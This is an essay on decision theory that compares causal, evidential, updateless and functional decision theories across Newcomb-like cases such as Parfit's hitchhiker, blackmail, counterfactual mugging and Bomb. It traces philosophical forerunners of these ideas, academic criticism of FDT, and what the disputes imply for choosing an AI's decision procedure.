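Let q be the share of a machine's Newcomb-like encounters in which the prediction doesn't depend on its new code. Son of CDT then wins, on average,

$990,000 − q × $979,000,

compared with $990,000 for the UDT machine. If q is one in a thousand, the difference is $979 per encounter, a little less than the contents of the small box. If q is a half, it is $489,500.

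Schmied thinks q is practically zero for people. Before adopting a policy of keeping such commitments, hardly anyone has had an enemy who studied them closely enough to predict what they would do afterwards. He and his commenters discussed whether cooperation with agents in distant parts of a very large universe is an exception, but did not settle it. Those agents' choices may be correlated with ours even though no signal passes between us.

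For AI systems q is also likely to be small, as long as the designer settles the matter before anyone else has a reason to study the machine. Most later predictors will study the machine itself or its behaviour, both of which depend on the code. The most likely exceptions are predictions based on the developer or on an earlier version of the system, and encounters with similar machines from other companies. Such encounters could become more common if companies use similar methods and data, but similar training is weak evidence that two machines will make the same choice in a case like Lewis's.

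A designer who can't decide between the criteria might still prefer UDT. She loses $1,000 by installing it if CDT is right and $979,000 by not installing it if the updateless criterion is right. If it makes sense to weigh those sums against each other, she should install UDT once she thinks the updateless criterion has more than about a one in a thousand chance of being correct. This threshold doesn't depend on q, which multiplies both sums. Other prizes could favour CDT, so this isn't a general argument for UDT, but it shows how a designer could choose without waiting for philosophers to agree.

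### Success-first decision theory

Bensinger also pointed out that some philosophers already judge decision theories by how well the people who follow them do. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) defends this approach. It compares the decision theorist to an engineer who invents theories and a scientist who tests them, as a pharmacologist tests drugs. The tests are thought experiments, and their results depend on what the experimenter varies.

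Suppose an experimenter varies the agent's act in Newcomb's problem. She must hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the prediction, so she finds that taking both boxes always brings in an extra $1,000. If she instead varies the theory the agent follows, she must let the prediction change too, because the theory influences it. Agents whose theory recommends taking one box then tend to get $1 million, and the others tend to get $1,000. Greene concludes that the argument over Newcomb's problem is about which of these experiments to run. Someone can insist that only causal effects matter and still favour taking one box, in both the ordinary and the transparent version.

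The success-first approach can disagree with EDT. In the medical case, an inherited condition causes both a disease and a liking for a harmless pleasure. Neither indulging in the pleasure nor following a particular decision theory affects who has the condition. People who follow a theory that recommends abstaining lose the pleasure and are just as likely to fall ill, so a success-first theory, like CDT, recommends indulging.

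Greene sets conditions on a fair test. The agent's beliefs must be accurate, it must have unlimited time and power to calculate, and nobody may reward or punish it merely for holding a particular theory. If a demon killed followers of CDT, we would learn nothing about how good CDT is, just as we would learn nothing about a drug by poisoning the patients who take it. These conditions are reasonable for a theory of rationality, but a developer can't rely on them. MacAskill points out that if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, you would hope your daughter followed something else. He expects the answer to "what should we code into an AI?" to be much messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, because it depends on what the world is like and how much computing power the agent has. Greene partly allows for this with a less idealised test, close to an engineering benchmark, which would specify a set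 of problems, the agent's abilities and a time limit, and rank theories by their weighted average results.

Success-first decision theory covers most of the design question, but it leaves out cases in which the prediction was made before the agent existed. The agent's theory had no influence on such a prediction, and Greene says that an experiment on such a case tests an "agent generator" rather than the agent's own rationality. He finds that question fascinating but separate. It matters to AI companies because they are agent generators, and these are among the cases in which Son of CDT and UDT give different advice.

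Greene's approach is a minority view among philosophers. Most contributors to the volume containing his essay defend the orthodox position that rationality applies first to choices, according to the review *Newcomb's Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Greene and Chrisoula Andreou are among those exploring the rival position that it applies first to dispositions to choose. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou surveys related arguments, which first evaluate ways of deliberating and then support acting on a beneficial one even when it goes against your present preferences. David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham had published similar theories by 2010.

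### What this means for redundancy

If Garfinkel is right, the mainstream literature is a poor substitute for research on what to build, and the redundancy argument is much weaker. But settling the academic dispute would then matter less to designers too. A designer who learned that R_CDT is correct would still build a machine that takes one box against future predictors, and her design would differ from a UDT supporter's only for the cases counted by q. The same applies to research that safety donors fund. If FDT is a claim about which acts are rational, it has no more bearing on design than a philosopher's defence of CDT. A donor who relies on Garfinkel's distinction should fund work on procedures, and on how machines would fare against the predictors and copies they are likely to meet.

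If Bensinger is right that the questions are continuous, philosophers' results bear directly on what MIRI wanted to know, and the charge of redundancy becomes more serious. MIRI would then have to argue that it made progress philosophers had not. Bensinger believes it did, and credits the habit of thinking about decisions the way computer scientists do.

Garfinkel's distinction seems sound, and the criteria probably agree about most of the machines anyone will build in the near future. The distinction is a good reply to the complaint that fifty years of argument about rational acts has made AI-safety decision theory redundant. But AI-safety researchers could still be repeating the work of philosophers who asked which dispositions and plans serve an agent best, some of them decades before MIRI took up the question.

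## Did philosophers propose these theories first?

Your car has broken down in a desert and you have no money on you. A driver offers to take you to town if you will pay him $1,000 once you get there, but he will take you only if he predicts that you will pay. The philosopher Derek Parfit came up with the original story, and AI-safety researchers call it Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose your life is worth $1,000,000 to you and the driver's predictions are right 99% of the time. If you are someone who pays, your expected payoff is 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. If you aren't, it is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

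Once you are in town, though, paying costs $1,000 and gets you nothing. A causal decision theorist keeps the money because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An evidential decision theorist keeps it too, because she already knows she has been rescued and paying would give her no new evidence about it. The driver will probably foresee this and leave them both in the desert. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky listed this as a case where both standard theories lose and his own wins. By then, at least two philosophers had published theories on which you should pay the driver.

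### Gauthier, McClennen and Fisher

David Gauthier wanted to show that moral behaviour can be rational even for people who care only about their own interests. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he evaluates dispositions, or settled tendencies to choose in a certain way. A disposition is rational if you can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other, and an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. He recommends constrained maximisation, under which you cooperate with people you expect to cooperate and otherwise do what benefits you most.

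Constrained maximisation pays only if people can read each other well enough. Suppose two people get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets nothing and the other gets $3. Half the population are constrained maximisers and the rest always defect. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a defector for another constrained maximiser. A constrained maximiser can then expect 1 + 0.5p − 0.5q dollars and a defector 1 + q, so constrained maximisation pays better when p is more than three times q. If p is 80% and q is 20%, a constrained maximiser averages $1.30 and a defector $1.20, but if q rises to 30%, the defector averages five cents more. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions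 imperfectly but better than by guessing.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) evaluates plans. A sophisticated chooser, in McClennen's terms, foresees that she won't pay the driver, so she rejects the plan "ride and pay" as one she can't carry out. A resolute chooser adopts that plan and pays once in town because she adopted it. This gets her home, but it isn't obvious what a resolute chooser should do if she never had a plan, for example because she heard about a predictor only after the prediction.

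In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's disposition-based account. He thinks intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He prefers his own because it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. Forum members who compared his theory with Yudkowsky's asked what it implies if a predictor examined the universe before you were born. One suggested moving the "critical point", the time at which the theory evaluates your dispositions, back before the prediction. But then the theory has to evaluate the dispositions of whatever physical system later produced you, and it is strange to call those your dispositions.

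### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

The closest forerunner appears in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), which starts from a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth an amount proportional to its size. But if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will lose her place in Eden, a loss of 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece leaves her slightly better off. So if she follows CDT or EDT, she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

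Arntzenius and his co-authors didn't blame the theories. They thought Eve's trouble was that she couldn't bind herself to stop. Meacham objects that telling her she would be fine if she could bind herself amounts to telling her that she would be fine in some other situation. He also constructs a rule that helps an Eve who cannot bind herself. It evaluates comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The value of a strategy S is

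CoEU(S) = Σ ic(wᵢ : S) × iu(wᵢ),

where ic(wᵢ : S) is the agent's initial credence in the possible world wᵢ on the supposition that she follows S, and iu(wᵢ) is the utility she initially gave that world. She finds the best strategy and does what it assigns to the problem in front of her. The supposition can be evidential or causal, so there are two versions.

Meacham's rule is very close to UDT. In footnote 34, he says that it differs from the proposals of Gauthier and McClennen because it requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. You do what you would have bound yourself to do, even if you never considered it. He suggests reading the initial credences as those the agent ought to have with no evidence. In the same footnote, he sketches a version that assigns a strategy to every possible agent, so that different agents can coordinate as one person's earlier and later selves do.

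### Spohn's route from causal decision theory

Wolfgang Spohn was a committed two-boxer from 1976 until a few years before he wrote up his new view. He first presented the argument for that view in April 2003 and published it in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012). Unlike the others, he keeps the causal decision theorist's way of evaluating options and changes the causal diagram.

Spohn separates the act of taking a box from the decision to take it, meaning the state of mind that causes the act. Eells's tickle defence, which favours taking both boxes, had assumed that an unknown third factor influences both your decision and the prediction. Spohn proposes that the decision itself causes both the act and the prediction. Deciding on one box then helps cause the million to be there, so a causal decision theorist can consistently take one box.

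Spohn finds this easier to see in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a few hours. She can read your intentions, and you get the money whether or not you drink. By tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't intend to. Spohn replies that the scientist has asked you to make up your mind by midnight, and that this includes refusing to reconsider. He concludes that a rational person decides to drink, gets the money and drinks.

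Newcomb's problem fits this account less well, because you may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has left. Spohn suggests that you might have been committed to taking one box all along without having thought about it, just as you have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. In related work, he extended the method to support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

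### Five cases compared

The comparison needs one more case, in which a blackmailer has a secret of yours whose release would cost you $1,000. He demands $100 to keep quiet. Making the threat costs him a little, so he makes it only if he predicts that you will pay, and he is right 99% of the time. Someone who would pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $100 = $99. Someone who would refuse is threatened only when the blackmailer predicts wrongly, and can expect to lose 0.01 × $1,000 = $10. But once a threat has arrived, refusing costs $1,000 and paying costs $100.

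The table gives each theory's advice after the agent has seen the million, reached town, received the threat, or learned that the coin landed tails.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Parfit's hitchhiker | Blackmail | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes (disputed) | Both boxes | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| EDT | One box (disputed) | Both boxes | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
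| Gauthier (1986) | One box | One box | Pay | Refuse (disputed) | Silent |
| Meacham, evidential version | One box | One box | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| FDT | One box | One box | Pay | Refuse | Disputed |
| UDT | One box | One box | Pay | Refuse | Pay |

Spohn disputes the usual reading of CDT in the first column, and Eells disputes the usual reading of EDT with his tickle defence. Some of the other entries apply a theory's rule to a case its author didn't discuss. For example, Meacham confirms that the evidential version of his theory takes one box in the transparent case, but the answers for blackmail and counterfactual mugging come from putting numbers into his formula. His causal version is harder to classify. If the prediction came before the agent was born, her strategy can't influence it, and she takes both boxes for much the same reason as Son of CDT.

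Gauthier's entry for blackmail is uncertain because he later changed his test. By 1994 he held that you should stick to a course of action only if you can still expect to do better by continuing than if you had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay passes this test, since without it she would have died in the desert. A policy of refusing blackmail fails if a threat comes anyway, because the victim will lose $1,000 by refusing, and without the policy she would have expected to lose only $99. Under the same test, you should not pay in counterfactual mugging. His 1986 rule gives no clear answer in that case because it doesn't specify whether to assess the disposition before or after the toss.

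In counterfactual mugging, an FDT agent refuses to pay if she takes the result of the toss into account before she sets the output of her decision function, as in timeless decision theory. Otherwise she pays, as she would under UDT.

The theories in the last three rows are similar enough that one objection applies to all of them. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz groups Fisher's theory, Meacham's and FDT together and imagines a demon who fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both of the demon's boxes, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon is less likely than the usual predictor. A commenter replied that people often reward each other for being trustworthy and seldom reward the opposite. That seems right about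 people, but the argument depends on what our world is like.

### A coin and a digit of pi

In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, you are asked to pay $100 if a coin lands tails, and you win $10,000 if it lands heads and you would have paid on tails. With an initial credence of one half in heads, Meacham's formula assigns an expected value of $4,950 to a policy of paying, as UDT does. More generally, if h is the initial probability of heads, paying is the better strategy whenever h × $10,000 > (1 − h) × $100, which is true when h is more than 1 in 101, or about 0.99%.

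By the end of 2009, LessWrong members were discussing a version without a coin, under the title *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Suppose the predictor uses the billionth digit of pi. If it is odd, she gives you $10,000 provided that you would have paid her $100 had it been even. She tells you that it is even and asks for the money. Before she told you, you hadn't calculated the digit and would have called odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying was again worth $4,950. But the digit was always even, so for anyone who had calculated it, the policy was worth 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100.

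Before the coin was tossed, heads was really possible, and everyone can agree to judge the policy from that time, but there was never such a time for a digit of pi. Suppose two programs are identical except that one was built with a table of pi's digits in its memory. Judged by what each knew when it was built, the program with the table should refuse and the other should pay. A third program has a quick but unreliable method of estimating digits, which gives the billionth a 0.5% chance of being odd. For that program, the expected value of paying was 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, so it should refuse. If its method had been slightly worse and had put the chance at 2%, it should have paid. It seems arbitrary that the right policy should depend on how much arithmetic the agent had done by some chosen starting point. The agent can't start from complete ignorance of mathematics either,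 because then it couldn't work out which policy is best.

Meacham's theory doesn't solve this. He represents beliefs by a probability function over possible worlds, and the digit is even in every possible world. His agent therefore gives "odd" a probability of zero even before she has any evidence, and refuses to pay. She has never been unsure about arithmetic, so the theory doesn't cover agents who have been. A defender could add impossible worlds in which the digit is odd, but would then have to say what happens in them and how likely they are. McClennen's resolute chooser should pay if she made a plan before hearing the digit, but otherwise she has no plan to follow.

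UDT doesn't solve this problem either. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai assumed the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies probabilities for mathematical claims, and he called the handling of such uncertainty an open problem. But unlike the forerunners' theories, his has a place for a solution. The problem is the best candidate for a question about decisions that the forerunners leave unsettled, and progress on it depends on a theory of logical uncertainty.

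### How Yudkowsky and Dai got there

Yudkowsky knew at least part of the academic debate. In *Ingredients*, he tells readers to study Judea Pearl's book on causality and *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*, a 1985 anthology on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. He also recommends Marion Ledwig's thesis on Newcomb's problem and mentions Joyce's book on CDT. He doesn't mention Gauthier, McClennen or Fisher, although the anthology contains a chapter by Gauthier defending constrained maximisation.

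Dai later recalled that Yudkowsky held back his theory to test other people's ability to do this kind of research. Yudkowsky dropped hints and asked staff at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) to work out what he had found, but none of them got very close. Dai had come to the subject from puzzles about how to reason when there may be many copies of you. He had looked for ways to avoid updating on evidence in those puzzles, and had mostly given up on finding anyone interested. He had also accepted what he took to be the academic view, that it is rational to take both boxes and to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The hints led him to connect these ideas with AI, and he combined his guess at Yudkowsky's theory with his own work and LessWrong discussions, chiefly Nesov's contributions.

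In Dai's first version, the agent chose an output separately for each input it might receive. This fails if, for example, a predictor copies you, labels the copies 1 and 2, and pays out only if one picks A and the other picks B. The copies need a joint policy, such as "A if I am 1, B if I am 2". Dai made that correction in February 2010, the same year Meacham published a theory in which the agent also chooses a whole strategy at once. Dai's first post appeared in August 2009, before Meacham's article, but Meacham thanks the participants of two conferences, so he had probably been working on his theory for some time. The two discoveries look independent.

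Other people noticed the resemblance to older work quite early. By August 2010, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* had criticised what it called the "Eliezer-Gauthier methodology", arguing that someone can reward you for an irrational disposition without making the resulting act reasonable. A forum member who pointed out Fisher's paper said it had taken about fifteen minutes to find. Yet Schwarz still complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper neglected Fisher and Gauthier. In the 2019 question-and-answer thread, Shlegeris guessed that these complaints were "completely legitimate". Bensinger added that the paper explained its relation to earlier work poorly because its authors were AI researchers who knew the philosophical literature less well.

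### What was new

AI-safety researchers rediscovered the central idea of judging something broader than the single act. Gauthier had it by 1986, and the advice to pay the driver or take one transparent box follows from his rule. A philosophy journal published the further idea, that you should keep commitments you never actually made, within a year of Dai's post. Neither source copied the other, but a donor who funded work on that idea today would be paying for something already published.

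The treatment of computation does seem to be new. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky describes his theory as an extension of causal networks that represents the decision-maker as a computation and allows for uncertainty about related computations. He argues for it with an earlier version of the calculator example, in which one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both set to multiply 123 by 456. If you know the exact physical state of each, an ordinary causal diagram treats their displays as independent, because you already know everything that could have influenced both. But if you haven't done the multiplication and learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will expect the same on Venus. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the answer, with arrows to both displays. If two calculators showed 56,088 and a third showed 56,086, you would treat the displays as evidence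 about that node and conclude that the third had gone wrong.

Nothing in Spohn's diagram does this job. His common cause is an event in someone's mind, and an event on Mars has no influence on a calculator on Venus. Meacham's evidential version can recommend cooperating with a copy of yourself, because your strategy is evidence about the copy's, but it doesn't distinguish computations that must agree from things that are merely correlated. When LessWrong members later discussed Meacham's article, one thought it amounted to the original UDT, and another replied that it lacked UDT's picture of the agent as an algorithm. Both comments seem fair. That picture matters most in the pi case, where the agent is uncertain about a calculation, and in dealings between programs that can inspect each other.

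The fact that a philosopher published a theory first is also weaker evidence than it may seem that universities would have developed it without a funder's help. Meacham introduced cohesive decision theory mainly as a counterexample, to show that some rule could keep Eve in Eden, and put most of his discussion of its merits in a footnote. Few philosophers seem to have developed it further, while AI-safety researchers and forum members put far more work into an almost identical idea they had found independently.

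## Why have academic decision theorists rejected functional decision theory?

MIRI researchers Yudkowsky and Soares tried to interest philosophers in their version of the idea by submitting their paper on functional decision theory (FDT) to a philosophy journal, but the editors rejected it. One referee, Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory (CDT), later published his complaints, which is unusual for a referee. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says he recommended letting them resubmit after major revisions, but they had already revised the paper once and it still had serious problems. He thinks it could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision, and denies that the editors rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders.

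The rejection alone is weak evidence against the paper, and far less informative than the referee's reasons, because highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. If one submission in five is good, and journals reject 80% of the good ones and 99% of the rest, they accept 4.8% overall. A rejection then raises the probability that a paper is not good from 80% to only about 83%.

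Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point but did not state it clearly. In some passages the agent supposes that she performs an act, and in others she makes the different supposition that FDT recommends it. If FDT recommends refusing blackmail, she will probably never receive a threat, so she will never refuse one. If she evaluates refusal by supposing that FDT recommends it, she is therefore looking mostly at situations in which she doesn't refuse anything.

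That ambiguity also undermined Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem carries over to FDT. The theorem assumes that you perform an act in the scenario where you suppose you have chosen it, and that assumption fails in the blackmail case. Schwarz also doubted that anyone knows how to reason about impossible suppositions. He found the paper's attack on the rival theories weak because it treated some well-known cases as failures of CDT or evidential decision theory (EDT), which defenders of those theories deny.

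Soares had more success with an academic decision theorist as co-author. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) sets out FDT and was published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. The title refers to Gibbard and Harper's story of a man who knows that Death will be waiting for him in either Damascus or Aleppo. Suppose he is in Damascus, values his life at $1,000,000, and would have to pay $1,000 to travel to Aleppo. Death predicts his choice correctly 99% of the time, and he has no way to choose at random, such as tossing a coin.

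An FDT agent reasons that Death has probably foreseen whatever her decision function outputs. Staying is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and leaving is worth $1,000 less because of the fare, so she stays. A causal agent starts with some probability p that Death is in Damascus. Staying is then worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 and leaving is worth p × $1,000,000 − $1,000. If p is above 50.05% he should leave, but once he leans towards leaving, p falls and he should stay. If his deliberation settles at 50.05%, he will think he has about an even chance of surviving in either city, although Death finds 99% of the people in his position.

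Levinstein and Soares add new counterexamples to both CDT and EDT. In one, the best act is causally dominated, as taking one box is in Newcomb's problem. They argue that FDT handles all of these cases. Their paper brought FDT into the academic literature but persuaded few academics.

### Blackmail, and two ways of keeping score

Schwarz thinks FDT is wrong as well as badly presented. In his version of the blackmail case, exposure would ruin you and permanent silence costs only $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain you will never face anything like this again. FDT still recommends refusing to pay. Schwarz calls this insane, because you can't choose not to have received the threat. He admits that he cannot prove this to someone who disagrees.

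FDT's advice depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who will pay. Suppose he demands $1, ruin would cost you $1,000,000, and he threatens only people he expects to pay. If his error rate is e, people who pay lose (1 − e) × $1 on average, and people who refuse lose e × $1,000,000. Refusing is the better policy only when e is below about one in a million. Against a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time, refusers lose $10,000 on average and payers lose 99 cents, so an FDT agent would pay too. FDT gives the shocking advice to refuse only when the predictor is far more accurate than any human blackmailer is likely to be.

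Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom you compare. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay do better. If the blackmailer predicts accurately enough and you also count the people he left alone, those who would refuse do better. Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its whole life should count everyone. But he thinks a theory of rational choice should be judged by how well its followers do across a wide range of problems, regardless of how those problems arose. By that test, he says, selfish followers of CDT generally do better.

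FDT's defenders answer that a policy's success should be judged over all the cases it will face, including those in which it deters a threat. One of them commented on Schwarz's post that the losing cases are impossible if the predictor is perfect, because an infallible blackmailer would never threaten someone who was going to refuse. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind, so the cases are possible. They are still very rare, which is why the two tests give such different results.

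Philosophers have been careless about this too. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) criticises Levinstein and Soares for saying, without any formal reason, that EDT gets Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus right and CDT gets them wrong. He criticises Joyce for being equally brief in favour of CDT. His own test is to imagine imposing one decision theory on a whole population, perhaps through education, and measuring how people fare. Under certain assumptions, the winner is a new theory he calls personal decision theory, in which each agent maximises her own estimate of what an act would do for her in particular. His test is at least explicit, but someone who prefers Schwarz's test has no reason to accept the ranking.

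### Procreation

In Schwarz's next case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. So under FDT he should have children. A follower of CDT would recognize that he already exists, have no children and live happily.

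Suppose a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0, and the father's choice matches the son's with a probability of 95%. For an FDT agent, having children is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and having none is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5. Unlike in blackmail, where your willingness to refuse can influence a blackmailer who studies you, nothing about the son influences what his father did. An engineer building only the son would therefore have no reason to give him FDT.

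Defenders object that the happy son benefits from having a father who followed FDT. They propose a fairer comparison, in which each son and his father follow the same theory. In that comparison, most of the possible sons in FDT families exist and are miserable, while most of those in CDT families are never born. The average score across all possible sons is 9.5 for FDT and 5 for CDT, but across the sons who exist it is 10 for FDT and 100 for CDT. FDT does better only if the average includes people who never existed, and it is hard to see why a living man should include them when deciding how to live.

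### Agents who care about each other

Schwarz suggests another way to get the benefits FDT promises. Suppose the police have arrested a woman and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Selfish followers of CDT both confess and serve five years.

Suppose the woman minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve ten years in total if she confesses and two if she stays silent. If the clone confesses, they serve ten years either way. Silence is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so CDT recommends it. Pride can similarly protect a man from blackmail. If he would rather expose his blackmailer than pay, he will refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Schwarz thinks evolution may have favoured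 feelings like these over a different theory of choice. For a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

Defenders complain that this changes the problem instead of solving it, and that each case needs its own adjustment. A designer would also have practical worries. The caring prisoner stays silent whenever there is any chance that the other prisoner will too, even if the other is a selfish stranger who then confesses and leaves her with ten years. An FDT agent stays silent only when the other prisoner's choice depends on the same reasoning as her own. Making a powerful machine vengeful also seems unwise, even if it deters blackmail.

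### Bomb

William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* after the researcher Carl Shulman suggested a quick way to get at the disagreement between the two communities. He apologises in it for being sloppier than he would be in a philosophy paper, but his main example has become the standard objection to FDT.

You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying she predicted you would take Right. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice cannot affect anyone else or your reputation.

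Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take Left, because if your decision function outputs "Left", it also did so in the simulation, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks taking Left violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that when you know exactly what you would get from each act, you should choose the one with the highest payoff. He thinks any decision theory should respect this principle.

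Before the prediction, a policy of taking Right was certain to cost $100, while a policy of taking Left had a 10⁻²⁴ probability of killing you. Taking Left was therefore the better policy unless you valued your life at more than $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴), roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. As with blackmail, the result depends on the predictor's extraordinary accuracy. If she were wrong once in 10,000 cases and you valued your life at $10 million, taking Left would have an expected cost of $1,000, so an FDT agent would take Right and pay the $100.

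Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory (UDT), replied at length in the comments on MacAskill's critique. He compares the person looking at the bomb to a gambler who was right to take a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, but was unlucky and lost. Demski thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should also say how agents come to face it. We can then judge a policy as UDT does, by how good it looked beforehand.

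MacAskill replied that it is absurd to judge a choice by beliefs you have since revised. Suppose you used to expect that you would prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. Judged by your old beliefs, he says, you should still choose avocado. Demski pointed out that a policy can respond to what you learn. Even by your old beliefs, "eat whichever I turn out to like" was a better policy than "eat avocado". This answers the sandwich example, but in Bomb the best policy by your old beliefs is to take Left even after you have seen the bomb in it. Both sides can agree on which policy is best by those beliefs and still disagree about whether that matters to someone who can see the bomb.

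Another commenter, also sympathetic to UDT, thought MacAskill was partly right. If the simulated person saw no bomb in Left, she would have taken Left, so a real person who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and UDT recommends Right. If the simulated person did see a bomb, a person who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she cares only about herself, she should then take Right, because her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated. UDT cannot recommend this, because it evaluates whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter thought this was a problem for humans but not for AI, since nobody needs to build an AI that is selfish in this way.

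### When do two machines run the same algorithm?

MacAskill also argues that FDT gives no definite advice until someone explains when two machines count as running the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing on both, but they compute the same function in different notation if the foreign sign means the opposite. MacAskill thinks only our interpretation settles which function the foreign calculator computes. Our interpretation would then also settle whether a predictor has run your algorithm, and so whether an FDT agent should take one box.

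One reply is that we need only ask whether learning one calculator's answer would help you work out the other's, which it would, because you just change the sign. But learning about a mere correlation can help you in the same way, and FDT is supposed to ignore mere correlations. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* instead thinks the calculators run one algorithm with different labels, based on the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation. Demski accepts that the problem is a big challenge for FDT, and adds that anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computations a brain performs needs to solve it too.

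MacAskill also worries that most predictors wouldn't run your algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where you come from. As with the predictor who checks for a gene, an FDT agent would presumably take both boxes. Demski is willing to accept that, but MacAskill thinks it removes much of the reason for wanting FDT, because the appeal of taking one box never depended on how the predictor worked.

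Neal strengthens this worry by arguing that a realistic predictor would rely on statistical patterns, and that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating your thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as some theories of mind imply, you cannot tell whether you are the simulated person. CDT then recommends taking one box, because your choice may cause the predictor to fill it (assuming you want the real person to get the money). If Neal is right, FDT and CDT probably agree about both kinds of predictor. FDT agents who met the statistical kind would take both boxes and end up poorer than people who took one, which is the objection FDT's supporters raise against CDT.

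### How many philosophers accept FDT?

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher and causal decision theorist who helped to found the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, gave a milder verdict in an interview with 80,000 Hours before the *Journal of Philosophy* paper appeared. She said that nobody had written up FDT and its relatives with the precision and rigour usual in discussions of CDT and EDT. She couldn't tell whether they were a real competitor or "intriguing ideas that might one day in the future lead to a rigorous alternative".

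The argument resumed in June 2026, when the blog Bentham's Bulldog published *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The essay says that the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT is "literally zero". It originally made an exception for Levinstein, who helped to get FDT into a leading journal, but a correction says that he doesn't accept the theory either. It concludes that FDT's supporters should explain why beginners often like the theory's answers and experts almost never do.

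One reader replied that the essay counted the wrong people. This reader argued that the most accomplished philosophers now do some of their work outside universities, including at leading AI companies, and that a significant share of them accept some version of FDT. Another reader thought critics should be able to reject the theory and still recognise its important ideas.

Neither claim about numbers has good evidence, since the essay cites no survey and the reply names no philosophers. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey doesn't settle the matter, because its question on Newcomb's problem was only about how many boxes to take. "Zero" may be right or nearly right for people who publish on decision theory and endorse FDT by name. But it would be misleading as a count of philosophers who think you should sometimes follow the best plan or disposition even when a different act would now have a better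 outcome, because Gauthier, McClennen and Fisher all defended such views.

### What the rejection is evidence of

Most specialists already favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, so they were bound to disagree with FDT about the case that motivates it. Ten critics who all start from CDT therefore provide much less evidence than ten who reached the same conclusion independently. Most critics were also judging FDT as an account of which acts are rational, and Bentham's Bulldog explicitly sets aside the question of how to program an AI. Their verdict is reasonable evidence that FDT is unfinished and that its advice in extreme cases is hard to accept, but weak evidence about what kind of AI to build.

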